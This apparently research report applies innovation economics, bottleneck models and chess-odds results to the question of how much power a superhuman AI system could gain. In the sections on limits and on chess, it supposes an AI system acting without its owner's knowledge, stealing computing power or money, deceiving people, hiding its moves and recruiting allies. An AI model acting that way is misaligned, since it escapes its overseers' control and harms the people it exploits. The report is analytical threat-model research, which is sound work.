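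A collection of patents can be a complementary asset. In electronics, where one product may use many patented inventions, companies often let each other use their patents, and a newcomer without patents has little to offer in return. Smaller companies were more likely to cite the cost of defending a patent in court as a reason not to apply. Ceccagnoli matched the survey to companies' stock market values and found that patenting to keep rivals out helped most when an established company had market power or faced a threat of entry.

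The survey's main weakness is that it counts innovations without weighing their value. Cohen and colleagues point out that patents might protect only a tenth of a company's innovations, but that tenth could account for 90 percent of their total value. The answers are also opinions, and they come mostly from companies that already had factories and customers. The median company in the main analysis had 3,309 employees and annual sales of $555 million. The survey is therefore better evidence about how successful companies stay ahead than about how an inventor with only an invention would do.

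How well a method protects inventions can also change quickly. In a similar survey in 1983, managers ranked secrecy as the least effective major method of protecting new products, but by 1994 it was tied for the most effective. Cohen and colleagues could not explain the change, which appeared even when they compared only large companies in the same industries.

### Whether incumbents gain or lose from a new technology

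Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, tested Teece's distinction between generic and specialized assets. They studied established companies (incumbents) in four American industries from 1972 to 1997. Each industry went through a technological change that made much of the incumbents' technical knowledge obsolete. They predicted that incumbents' returns would fall if newcomers could sell the new technology using generic assets, and rise if selling it required specialized assets that incumbents owned.

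To test this, they estimated how the trend in returns changed. Leaving out some control variables, their equation was:

return at time *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *d* × (*t* − *T*)

Here *T* is the date when the trend changes, and the last term counts only after that date. Returns grow or shrink at rate *b* before *T* and at rate *b* + *d* afterwards, so a negative *d* means that incumbents' prospects worsened. The researchers found *T* by searching for the date at which the change was statistically strongest. They also controlled for economic growth and for how concentrated each industry was.

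The table shows results for return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of shareholders' investment. An alliance here is a formal partnership between companies.

| Industry and new technology | Assets needed | Year of change | Change in trend (*d*) | Alliances per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers: personal computer | Generic | 1983 | −0.89 | 5 |
| Steel: electric arc furnace | Generic | 1981 | −1.54 | 6 |
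| Drugs: biotechnology | Specialized | 1986 | +0.38 | 78 |
| Telecommunications: wireless telephony | Specialized | 1985 | +0.26 | 53 |

All four industries moved in the predicted direction. Another measure, return on assets, gave the same pattern, though the result for telecommunications was weak.

The steel industry shows how newcomers can win with generic assets. Companies such as Nucor built "mini-mills" that melted scrap in electric arc furnaces, so they needed no coke ovens or blast furnaces. A mini-mill could compete at about a tenth the size of a traditional mill, and each ton of capacity cost about a tenth as much. Independent dealers were already selling steel, so the newcomers didn't need their own sales network. Mini-mills went from none of the American market to half of it in about 30 years, and many traditional producers went bankrupt.

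Makers of personal computers had a similar advantage. They bought standard parts and sold through shops and independent dealers. The incumbents' sales forces knew how to sell expensive machines to the central computing departments of large corporations, but this knowledge was of little use for selling cheap ones to households.

In biotechnology, by contrast, a start-up with a promising drug still had to get it through clinical trials. Developing a drug could cost more than $500 million and take up to 15 years, and about 90 percent of the compounds that entered trials never reached the market. Genentech developed Humulin, a genetically engineered human insulin, but the established drug company Eli Lilly managed the trials and sold it. By the late 1990s, established companies were marketing seven of the ten best-selling biotechnology drugs, although they had developed none of them. These companies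 kept about half of the revenue, which presumably left a large share for the inventors.

Rothaermel and Hill also compared incumbents with one another. Spare cash seemed to help more where assets were generic, perhaps because newcomers did not need a partner and incumbents had to buy the newcomers outright. Research skill helped more where assets were specialized, since an incumbent had to understand a partner's technology to use it well. The finding about research skill held for both measures of returns, but the one about cash was clear for only one measure.

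The sample has only two industries of each type. The telecommunications result may partly reflect the breakup of the AT&T telephone monopoly in 1984, and the drug companies may have earned more from traditional drugs as well as from biotechnology. The researchers also classified assets as generic or specialized by studying each industry's history, when they already knew how events had turned out.

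The study is also limited because it measures incumbents' returns, not inventors'. Both can gain if a new technology greatly enlarges a market. Some of the inventors were also insiders. For example, Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, conceived of cellular telephony in 1947.

### How fonts protected the makers of typesetting machines

A long history of one industry can show more clearly how an asset protects a company whose technology has fallen behind. Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, studied the typesetting machine industry from 1886 to 1990. These machines arrange text for printing, and for about 60 years they did so by casting type from molten metal. Mergenthaler Linotype, Intertype and Monotype dominated the industry during that period. A photographic method arrived in 1949, followed by machines using cathode ray tubes and then, in 1976, laser machines.

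*Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2014) cites Tripsas's interviews with managers and engineers, which suggested that the incumbents invested at least as much as newcomers. Yet the incumbents built technically inferior machines in all three generations. Newcomers displaced them in only one of the three, according to Study Smart's *Tripsas (1997): Unraveling the process of creative destruction*, a set of student notes on the paper. Of the three specialized assets the notes list, only font libraries kept their value throughout. Factories suited only one generation of machines, and sales and service networks became less important as the customers changed.

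*The Other Disruption* (Gans, 2016) explains why. Newspapers and publishers wanted their pages to keep the same look, which depended on particular fonts. A customer who wanted Helvetica had to get it from Mergenthaler, even though the company's only intellectual property in it was the trademark on the font's name. Until typesetting became digital, it was also hard to sell a font separately from the machine that used it.

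Photon, a newcomer, had no font library of its own. It adapted its competitors' fonts whenever customers wanted something other than the standard classics, according to the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *Typographer’s View of Phototypesetting*. Printers debated whether this was ethical, and Photon lost much of its early support, though it later recovered. Photon could use its better technology to reproduce the missing asset fairly easily, but doing so did not give it the same standing with customers as its competitors.

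Mergenthaler's first attempt at a photographic machine failed, and the company took ten years to bring one to market. Gans argues that its fonts gave it that time. But Intertype and Monotype owned fonts too, so fonts alone cannot explain why Mergenthaler did better. Gans thinks it did better because it hired experts in the new technology and designed a new machine from scratch, whereas Intertype added the technology to its existing machines. With so few companies, all in one industry, it is hard to tell how much each factor mattered.

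### When newcomers displaced incumbents that had the assets

Some incumbents lost even though they had the money, factories and customers that inventors usually lack. In steel and personal computers, newcomers could buy what they needed. In other cases, the incumbents' assets lost their value or led them to choose the wrong technology.

Kodak built the first digital camera in 1975, and by the early 1990s, 40 to 50 percent of its patents were for digital technology. It still failed to establish itself in digital cameras and filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012. By 1989, Polaroid was spending 42 percent of its research money on digital imaging, but it went bankrupt in 2001. Wu and colleagues argue that such companies may have had good reason to spend heavily on a less promising version of the new technology, because that version let them keep using their existing assets.

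Suppose a film company can develop one of two digital products. Product A would be worth 60 on its own, plus another 30 because it uses the company's film and photo shops. Product B would be worth 80 but wouldn't use the film or shops. The company chooses A, because 90 is more than 80. A newcomer with neither film nor shops chooses B, because A would be worth only 60 to it. If customers can then buy both, many may prefer B, and the film company's assets may be worth much less than the 30 it expected.

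Polaroid made a similar choice when it pursued a combined digital camera and printer that used its instant film. The National Cash Register Company bought an early computer maker in 1953 and had it redesign a binary computer to use decimal arithmetic, partly because binary machines frightened its salesmen. In both cases an existing asset influenced what the company tried to invent.

Some companies with threatened assets survive. Fujifilm also depended on photographic film, but it placed its digital imaging units within its main research division and found new uses for its knowledge of chemistry, such as materials for display screens. Gans credits Fujifilm's survival partly to its decision to define its business as information and images rather than film. This explanation is hard to test, because people can always find something in a surviving company's past that seems farsighted.

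A change in how a product's parts fit together can also defeat an incumbent. Gans describes Rebecca Henderson's research on photolithographic aligners, machines used in making computer chips. The industry went through four major design changes. On average, newcomers took more than half the market within their first year, while an incumbent that was first with a new design gained only 7 percent. Prices stayed stable, so the newcomers were not winning by charging less.

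Kasper Instruments introduced an aligner in 1965 and had half the market five years later. In 1973, it added a feature that could have greatly improved the machine, but customers rejected it. Canon succeeded with an improved version in the late 1970s. Kasper had not understood that the feature required a different relationship between the machine's parts. Canon, whose engineering teams had worked on several generations of machines, was the only incumbent to keep its market share through all four changes. This evidence weakens any simple claim that the owner of the assets wins, because an incumbent may not know how to use its assets with the new technology.

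Legal protection can hold off a larger rival while an inventor builds assets of its own. Polaroid, which invented instant photography, had this protection against Kodak. Kodak had a far bigger film business and entered the instant photography market in 1976, but it had to leave in 1986 after a court found that it had infringed Polaroid's patents. The patents did not protect Polaroid against digital cameras, which did not need to copy instant film.

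Protection also does limited good if the inventor does not build the assets in time. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel give the example of Immunex, a biotechnology company that launched the rheumatoid arthritis drug Enbrel in 1998. Sales reached $750 million in 2001, but Immunex had not built enough manufacturing capacity to meet demand. By 2002, a different drug, Johnson & Johnson's Remicade, had caught up.

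Ching, Gans and Stern (2018) point out in *Control Versus Execution* that securing legal control over an idea delays its launch, while a start-up that concentrates on running the business can move ahead of competitors. An inventor may therefore have to choose between legal protection against copying and an early lead over rivals.

Incumbents can also cooperate against newcomers. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) argue that this is their best option when a new technology replaces their manufacturing, distribution and sales assets. A newcomer that has outdone each incumbent separately may still have to compete with all of them together.

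### When start-ups cooperate with incumbents

Instead of competing with the companies that own the assets, start-ups can license their technology, form an alliance or sell themselves. In *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?*, Gans, Hsu and Stern (2002) predicted that cooperation would be more attractive if a start-up controlled its intellectual property, if deals were easy to negotiate, and if entering the market alone required large investments that it could not recover.

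They tested these ideas on a sample of more than 100 start-ups. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans, Hsu and Stern (2000) reported that start-ups were more likely to cooperate with incumbents if they had more control over intellectual property, if they had links to venture capitalists, and if specialized assets were relatively costly to control. Venture capitalists know people in an industry and can make bargaining easier. These findings fit the contrast between biotechnology, where start-ups usually worked with drug companies, and electronics, where many competed with incumbents.

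The researchers concluded that start-ups often compete with incumbents because they cannot make a safe deal with them. If a potential partner might copy an unprotected idea after seeing it, competing may be the better choice, even if it means building a second factory or sales network that society does not need. A start-up that competes with an established company is therefore not necessarily in a strong position.

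The study shows which strategy start-ups chose but not how much they earned from it. Venture capitalists may also have picked start-ups that were already attractive partners, in which case the investors' contacts explain less than the results suggest.

Start-ups can also compete at first and cooperate later. *Dynamic Commercialization Strategies for Disruptive Technologies* (Marx, Gans and Hsu, 2013) examined speech recognition, an industry whose history spans more than 50 years. "Disruptive" technologies perform worse than existing products at first but steadily improve. According to Gans's summary of the findings, newcomers introduced most of these technologies but typically ended up cooperating with incumbents or being bought by them.

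One of these newcomers, Vlingo, developed a mobile app that let people speak naturally instead of choosing from a fixed list of phrases. It wanted to license the technology to phone companies and app makers, but the early version was less accurate than existing software. So Vlingo first sold its own app to prove that customers wanted the technology. Success in the market gives a start-up a better alternative if negotiations fail, so an inventor without its own sales network may still gain from building a small one.

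### How much of the value innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators as a group kept about 2.2 percent of the total benefit to society from new technology, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. He used data on productivity and profits in American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001, and counted profits above the normal return on investment as the innovators' share.

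The number is so low partly because profits fade. Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the value of an innovation, and that this share then shrank by about 20 percent a year as others caught up. In a simple version of the calculation, an innovation produces the same benefit every year forever. If *s* is the innovator's initial share, *f* is the rate at which it fades, and *r* is the discount rate, which makes later benefits count for less, then:

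innovator's share of total value = *s* × *r* / (*r* + *f*)

With an initial share of 7 percent, a fading rate of 20 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent, the innovator keeps 2.3 percent, close to Nordhaus's estimate. If the share never faded, the innovator would keep the full 7 percent. If the innovator also prevented others from sharing the initial value, it could keep far more. The low average therefore depends on competition eventually reducing the innovator's share.

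Nordhaus's figure is an average for the whole economy, so it doesn't show how much the most successful innovators kept. It also leaves out ordinary returns on investment, which can be large. Some productivity growth may have come from things no company could own, such as public research. Counting those benefits as value that innovators failed to keep would make the innovators' share look too small.

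### Limits of applying these studies to AI

These studies measure profits, market shares, survival or business strategy, not power. General Electric took over much of the market for CT scanners without gaining any general authority over hospitals. Conversely, a supplier with modest profits may control something that others cannot do without. The share of profit an inventor kept is therefore only indirect evidence of how much power it gained.

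Profit still matters because it can buy assets. Even at Nordhaus's 2 percent, the owner of an AI system that produced benefits worth $10 trillion a year would receive $200 billion a year. The study by Rothaermel and Hill suggests that such money would be most useful for generic assets, such as standard equipment and the services of independent dealers, which a rich newcomer could buy quickly. Money alone would not have shortened a clinical trial by much or given Photon the fonts that printers trusted.

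The companies in these studies also operated mostly within the law. They fought over patents and sometimes copied one another, but they got their factories and sales networks by building, buying or sharing them. The samples barely cover theft or deception, which an AI system might use to get computing power or money. An AI system acting without its owner's knowledge would also lack some of the start-ups' options, because it would struggle to sign a contract or sue a partner who broke one.

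Companies in the samples could respond only as fast as their human staff allowed. Mergenthaler needed ten years and newly hired experts to produce its photographic machine, and EMI had to find people to sell and repair its scanners. An AI system that could do such work and run in many copies might acquire some specialized skills almost as easily as a company rents office space. Product design and customer training could then become generic assets for that system. A telephone company's switching network and a drug regulator's approval would not become generic in the same way, because neither consists mainly of skilled work that a newcomer can do for itself.

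No company in the samples had staff who were far better than the best humans at anything, but the new technologies were sometimes vastly better than the old ones. Rothaermel and Hill define such a change as an advance so large that no improvement could make the older technology competitive. In drugs and telecommunications, incumbents gained from changes of this size. But several companies could usually use the new technology, so the studies provide much less evidence about a single party that is far ahead of everyone else and stays ahead.

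It is also hard to predict which of these cases an AI system would resemble. Rothaermel and Hill write that until a technology exists, nobody can tell whether it will need generic or specialized assets. In their view, people might have predicted in 1973 that biotechnology would largely not change how drugs are sold and approved, but this became obvious only after at least a decade, during which many biotechnology companies tried and failed to become complete drug companies on their own.

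## How a scarce input limits the gain from an abundant one

A company that could design a new drug in an afternoon would still have to wait years for the results of clinical trials. The wait matters more when trials take up a larger share of the total time, and when better design can do less to make up for fewer trials. A simple formula describes each effect.

### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If the part takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *k* times faster, then:

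speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *k*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days: 60 for thinking, and 40 for building, testing and waiting. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the project takes 46 days. If thinking becomes instant, the project takes 40 days, which is only 2.5 times faster. If thinking instead takes 90 of the 100 days, instant thinking makes the project ten times faster. But a system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person already makes the project about nine times faster, so even a million-fold speedup would add little.

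Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same project with faster tools. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson noted that people with faster machines tend to take on larger problems. A team whose thinking became ten times faster could keep its 100-day schedule and do 600 days' worth of thinking in the 60 days set aside for it. The extra thinking might let the team run one good experiment instead of five poor ones, or it might only produce a longer report. Amdahl's law cannot be used to predict which, because it measures time and ignores how well one kind of work replaces another.

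### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. A common formula for the output of two equally important inputs is:

Y = (0.5·A^r + 0.5·B^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is output, A is the abundant input, such as an AI system's skill, and B is the scarce one, such as factory capacity. The elasticity is 1/(1 − r). The table shows output when B stays at 1 and A grows. Output starts at 1 in every row.

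| Elasticity | Output at A = 10 | Output at A = 100 | Limit as A grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 4.46 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2AB/(A + B). Raising A from 10 to 100 then adds only about 9 percent to output, which stays below 2 however large A gets. At an elasticity of 2, the same increase makes output seven times larger. The AI system is equally capable in every row, so two people can agree about what a system can do and still disagree about whether its skill would bring it much power, because they assume different elasticities.

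The elasticity also affects how income is divided between the owners of A and B. If the owners of each input compete with one another, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output, and at first the owners of A and B each receive half the income. Raising A to 100 cuts the share of A's owners to 1 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 but raises it to 91 percent at an elasticity of 2. Teece's rule that profit goes to the owner of the bottleneck fits the low-elasticity case. In that case, a single owner of A could earn more than competing owners would by restricting supply.

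Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, points out that the formula is a kind of average in which r sets the weight of the smallest input. When r is 1, output is the ordinary average of the inputs. As r falls, the smallest input counts for more, until output equals the smallest input. As r rises, output approaches the largest input, as in a market where only the best performer matters much.

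Jones gives the example of a sock factory in a poor country, where instructions for making socks are of little use if the owner cannot import knitting machines, get spare parts or thread, rely on the electricity supply, or meet legal requirements. A more dramatic case is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost with its crew of seven because an inexpensive rubber seal failed. But Jones also found that such "weak links" often had smaller effects than one might expect, because firms can find substitutes. Firms in rich countries have enough of them that a single missing input seldom ruins a project. A skilled newcomer in a rich economy would share that advantage if suppliers were willing to deal with it.

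### Weak links in economic growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a later paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies the idea to AI and whole economies. It starts from the economist William Baumol's "cost disease". When some industries become much more productive, their products get cheaper, and the slower industries take up a growing share of the economy. Growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Computers became roughly a hundred billion times faster after the Second World War, but economic growth did not speed up. Power plants made only modest gains over the same period and face limits set by thermodynamics.

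Aghion and colleagues also consider an AI system that improves its own intelligence without limit. If physical tasks are essential, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output could still explode if the system found a way to make physical work vastly more productive. The laws of nature might prevent this, and good new ideas might become harder to find no matter how intelligent the searcher is.

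Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If *s* is the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks and *σ* is the elasticity, then:

GDP afterwards / GDP before = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by a little under 20 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50 percent at 0.5. At 0.75, GDP would more than triple, and at 1 the gain would have no limit.

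Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarizes an essay in which Jones makes a similar calculation. If AI replaces all cognitive labor, which he counts as half of the economy's inputs, GDP rises by 19 percent. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives that result when the elasticity is about 0.2. At 0.5, GDP would double, so a forecast of modest gains depends heavily on the elasticity being low.

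The evidence suggests a low elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and cite estimates for machines and labor that range from 0.3 to 0.7. They also point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below one would produce this decline. But these figures come from a period when people had to operate the computers. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. A system that could make that decision might replace people far more easily.

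Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If machines across the whole economy keep improving at their historical rate, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than under constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, annual growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 in this second case, unless some essential tasks always need people.

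These numbers are preliminary and depend partly on an unusual input, ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks people had automated in each period. In the main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

GDP is also an imperfect guide to power because a party can gain power by doing damage. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, for example if someone uses a system that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. In the formula, the low elasticity that limits what a skilled party can build also increases the harm it can do by destroying one input. If both inputs start at 1 and an attacker destroys 90 percent of B, output falls by 57 percent at an elasticity of 2 but by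 82 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. An attacker might also demand payment for leaving a weak link alone, much as the petrochemical inventors could threaten to withhold a catalyst.

### Ways around a scarce input

Substitution tends to be easier over longer periods. When farm workers threshed grain by hand, better plows could not remove that bottleneck, but the combine harvester eventually did. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if Americans had automated no further tasks after 1950, while existing kinds of machines kept improving, the private business sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth. That further automation took seven decades, however, and a party with a temporary lead may not have that long.

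AI might shorten the wait. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks through one common stock of knowledge. He argues that in practice people would have strong incentives to direct research at the bottlenecks. He also suggests treating AI systems as an additional workforce that grows with investment, and doubts that relationships estimated from the past four decades will hold. He acknowledges that proposing these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

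In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a model in which research in one field speeds up research in others. In one simple simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the research in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI automates tasks fast enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, which depends partly on how far computing power can replace human researchers.

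A skilled agent could also redesign the process to need less of the scarce input. Suppose it learns to get twice as much from each unit of B. At an elasticity of 0.5, with A at 100, output rises from 1.98 to 3.92. Doubling A instead would add only half a percent. The best use of a superhuman skill may therefore be to reduce the need for whatever is scarce. Nucor did something similar by making steel from scrap, so it needed no blast furnaces.

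*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) studies jobs made up of steps that must happen in order. It shows that a firm may do best to give AI a step that people do better, if AI also does the steps on either side. One reason could be that handing the work to a person for one step and then back to AI causes a delay, which may outweigh the benefit of the person's better work. The paper's data fit the theory, since workers are more likely to use AI for a step when they also use it for the neighboring steps. But a firm can include a step in such a chain only if AI can do it at all, even badly. AI cannot sign a regulator's approval or skip the wait for a laboratory or a grid connection.

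These replies suggest that a single fixed elasticity is too simple. The economic model of AI automation in *GATE* (2025) uses one, though the paper acknowledges that the real relationship between human and AI labor is probably richer and changes over time. The estimates also describe whole industries, but a hacker who needs a server and a drug company that needs a clinical trial face different elasticities, so no economy-wide average can show what either could achieve.

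### Limited room for improvement

We have assumed so far that A can grow without limit, but at some tasks it cannot. Grace calls the gap between human performance and the best possible performance "headroom". No machine can beat a competent person at tic-tac-toe, because careful play by both sides always ends in a draw. An AI system might design better forks much faster than people do, but forks may already be 95 percent as good as they can be. An AI system probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow too quickly.

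Grace expects more headroom where people use inefficient methods. For example, people can keep only a few digits in mind at once, so someone might have predicted that calculators would far outdo them at arithmetic. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the fields that matter, but considers the question open.

Contests are different because success depends on being better than the opponent. As long as both sides keep competing, extra skill does not lose its value as a slightly better fork does. Small advantages can also add up over many games. A player who wins 55 percent of games has about an 84 percent chance of winning a 101-game match and about a 99.9 percent chance of winning a 1,001-game match. If the winner takes the whole prize, a slight edge in a long match is worth nearly all of it. But as Grace notes, the winner of a contest over a fixed prize gets no more than a human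 winner would have got.

The player also needs enough resources to survive early losses. Suppose the loser of each game pays the winner one coin, and the opponent has unlimited coins. A player who wins 55 percent of games and starts with one coin has only an 18 percent chance of never going broke. Starting with ten coins raises the chance to 87 percent, so a player with this edge needs a small reserve but not a large fortune.

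### Chess with missing pieces

Chess can be used to measure how large a disadvantage in resources greater skill can overcome. Volunteers have trained versions of the free chess engine Leela Chess Zero, such as LeelaQueenOdds and LeelaRookOdds, to play games that they start without one or more of their pieces. Ordinary engines choose moves to withstand perfect replies, which would make such positions hopeless. The odds versions look for moves likely to lead people into mistakes.

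Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on a match against 19 strong players that November, with prize money and measures against cheating. It also gives results from online games against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025) discusses a series of very fast games between one grandmaster and LeelaQueenOdds. Time controls are given as minutes per player for the whole game, plus seconds added after each move.

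| Missing | Time | Human opponents | Engine's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 + 30 | Two Jerusalem players | 2, 0, 0 |
| Rook | 90 + 30 | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 18, 8, 5 |
| Two knights | 90 + 30 | Jerusalem players, three aged 12 or 13 | 1, 3, 1 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 + 2 | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | 39, 11, 9 |
| Queen | 1 + 0 | One grandmaster | 12, 12, 9 |

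A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent, counting draws as half. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, in the long games, a human needs a rating of about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, to score 50 percent against its engine when the engine plays without a knight, and about 2400 when it plays without a rook. The project also estimates that a rook is worth about one pawn more than a knight at the start of a game, so at this level a pawn's worth of material makes up for roughly 200 rating points.

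Extra time helped the human players even more. With a rook missing, the engine performed like a player rated 2909 in games of a few minutes and like one rated 2321 in the long games. People usually play about 500 points better in slow games than in fast ones, so the extra time seems to have helped them slightly more than it would against a human opponent. The engine moved quickly in the long games too, while playing up to 12 opponents at once on a home computer.

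An extra second per move can affect whether the best players beat a chess engine. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a master who convincingly beat the engine when it played without its two knights, in games of three minutes plus one second per move. He had not done so when the engine gave up its queen in return for a knight. The organizers decided to start their next prize challenge with no added seconds.

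The people who beat the engine in Jerusalem had to play almost perfectly. They all had an accuracy of at least 97 percent in the games they won, as measured by another engine, and some people lost with more than 90 percent. The winners simplified the position, which left the engine fewer chances to confuse them. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares playing against the engine to playing while tired, because the human keeps making blunders.

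The engines have also improved at playing from a weak position. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that an early version playing without its queen performed at a Lichess rating of about 1800, roughly the level of a good club player, in games of moderate length. By December 2025, a person needed to be almost an international master to break even in fast games. The time limits differ, so the two results don't give an exact rate of progress. The project expects its odds engines to keep improving much faster than is possible in standard chess, which suggests that play from a weak position can still get much better.

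This is good evidence that skill can replace a lot of resources when the side with more resources makes mistakes under time pressure. But chess is a limited guide to power, because its rules protect the side with fewer pieces. The opponent cannot bring extra pieces, stop the clock to think for a month, or refuse to let the engine move. The players in Jerusalem could not consult a chess engine, while a company defending itself against an AI system could use AI systems of its own. The odds engines had also played more than a million games by December 2025 and could keep playing after a loss, whereas a system that failed in its first attempt to steal computing power might not get a second.

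The rules also limit the engine. It can't hide its moves, recruit allies or persuade its opponent to give up material, whereas an AI system outside the game might do all three. Even within the game, skill can make up for missing material only up to a point. An engine with only its king left might still draw, but it cannot win, however well it plays, because a king alone cannot give checkmate.

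## Whether companies with the best AI models keep the value they create

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. To earn money from their skill at making these models, they also need chips, data centers and customers. The industry is therefore a current test of whether the makers of the best technology keep its value or lose it to the owners of other assets. But none of these companies is far ahead of the others, so the test is weaker evidence of what a company with a very large lead could do.

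### How long a lead in model quality lasts

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score, the Intelligence Index. A new version of the index came out on October 27, 2026, and the leader changed at least twice over roughly the next three weeks.

| Date in 2026 | First place | Close behind |
|---|---|---|
| October 27 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 57 |
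| October 28 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| November 18 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the top two places | Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 61 |

The Chinese technology column 老编聊科技 reported Gemini 4 Carbon's first-day scores in *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026). Google took the lead a day later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Two rival models had passed Carbon by the time Artificial Analysis published *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), so Carbon's lead lasted three weeks at most.

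The lead was also narrow. When Carbon ranked first overall, it had the best score in only four of the nine evaluations, and it trailed models from at least three other companies on one test of office work. A customer who wanted a model for office work had little reason to switch to Carbon.

Companies that lose the lead can regain it. In an earlier 2026 ranking, Google was four points ahead of Anthropic at less than half the cost, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google then released no new top-tier model for more than seven months and fell out of the top three. It returned on September 30 with Gemini 4 Argon, which tied with GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). If an early lead in AI strongly reinforced itself, Google should have found it harder to catch up.

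Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 on the version in use when it came out, but 30 on the version in use that September. The index also provides little information about unreleased models, and an overall score can hide a large lead in a single skill.

### Falling prices and open-weight models

Newer models can soon offer the same quality as older ones for much less money, so a company with a short lead may not be able to rely on its older models keeping their value. Three weeks after Carbon took first place, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon, on one of its settings, matched Carbon's overall score at less than half of Carbon's standard cost per task.

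Prices can also differ widely between the leading companies. In the November tests by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 as a coding agent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 58. The average cost per task was $6.86 with Neon, $12.61 with Opus 5.5 and $15.47 with Fable 5.2.

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the trained parameters, so many companies can run the same model and compete on price. The best of these models are Chinese, and in late 2026 they were some months behind the best closed models. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites a July 2026 report from the cloud platform Vercel in which open-weight models made up 29 percent of the volume on its service. He adds that anyone who runs such a model still needs computing infrastructure and systems for serving customers, and that Chinese developers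 might stop releasing the parameters if they caught up.

Falling prices help customers but do not necessarily reduce a company's revenue, since people may buy much more. Companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. On Vercel's platform, OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of those tokens at published prices grew only about 15 percent. These figures cover one platform over one month, and the gap may reflect customers moving to OpenAI's cheaper models rather than falling prices.

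### Anthropic and Nvidia in late 2026

Anthropic develops models, and Nvidia designs the chips that much of the AI industry uses. The table compares their most recent quarters. Anthropic's results come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and Nvidia published its results on November 17. Nvidia's commitments come from *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026).

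| $ billion | Anthropic | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended | September 30 | October 25 |
| Revenue | 17.0 | 115.8 |
| Revenue a year earlier | 1.4 | 57.0 |
| Operating profit or loss | −0.6 | 77.5 |
| Net profit or loss | −23.3 | 65.3 |
| Future spending commitments | 895.4 | 390 (to suppliers) |

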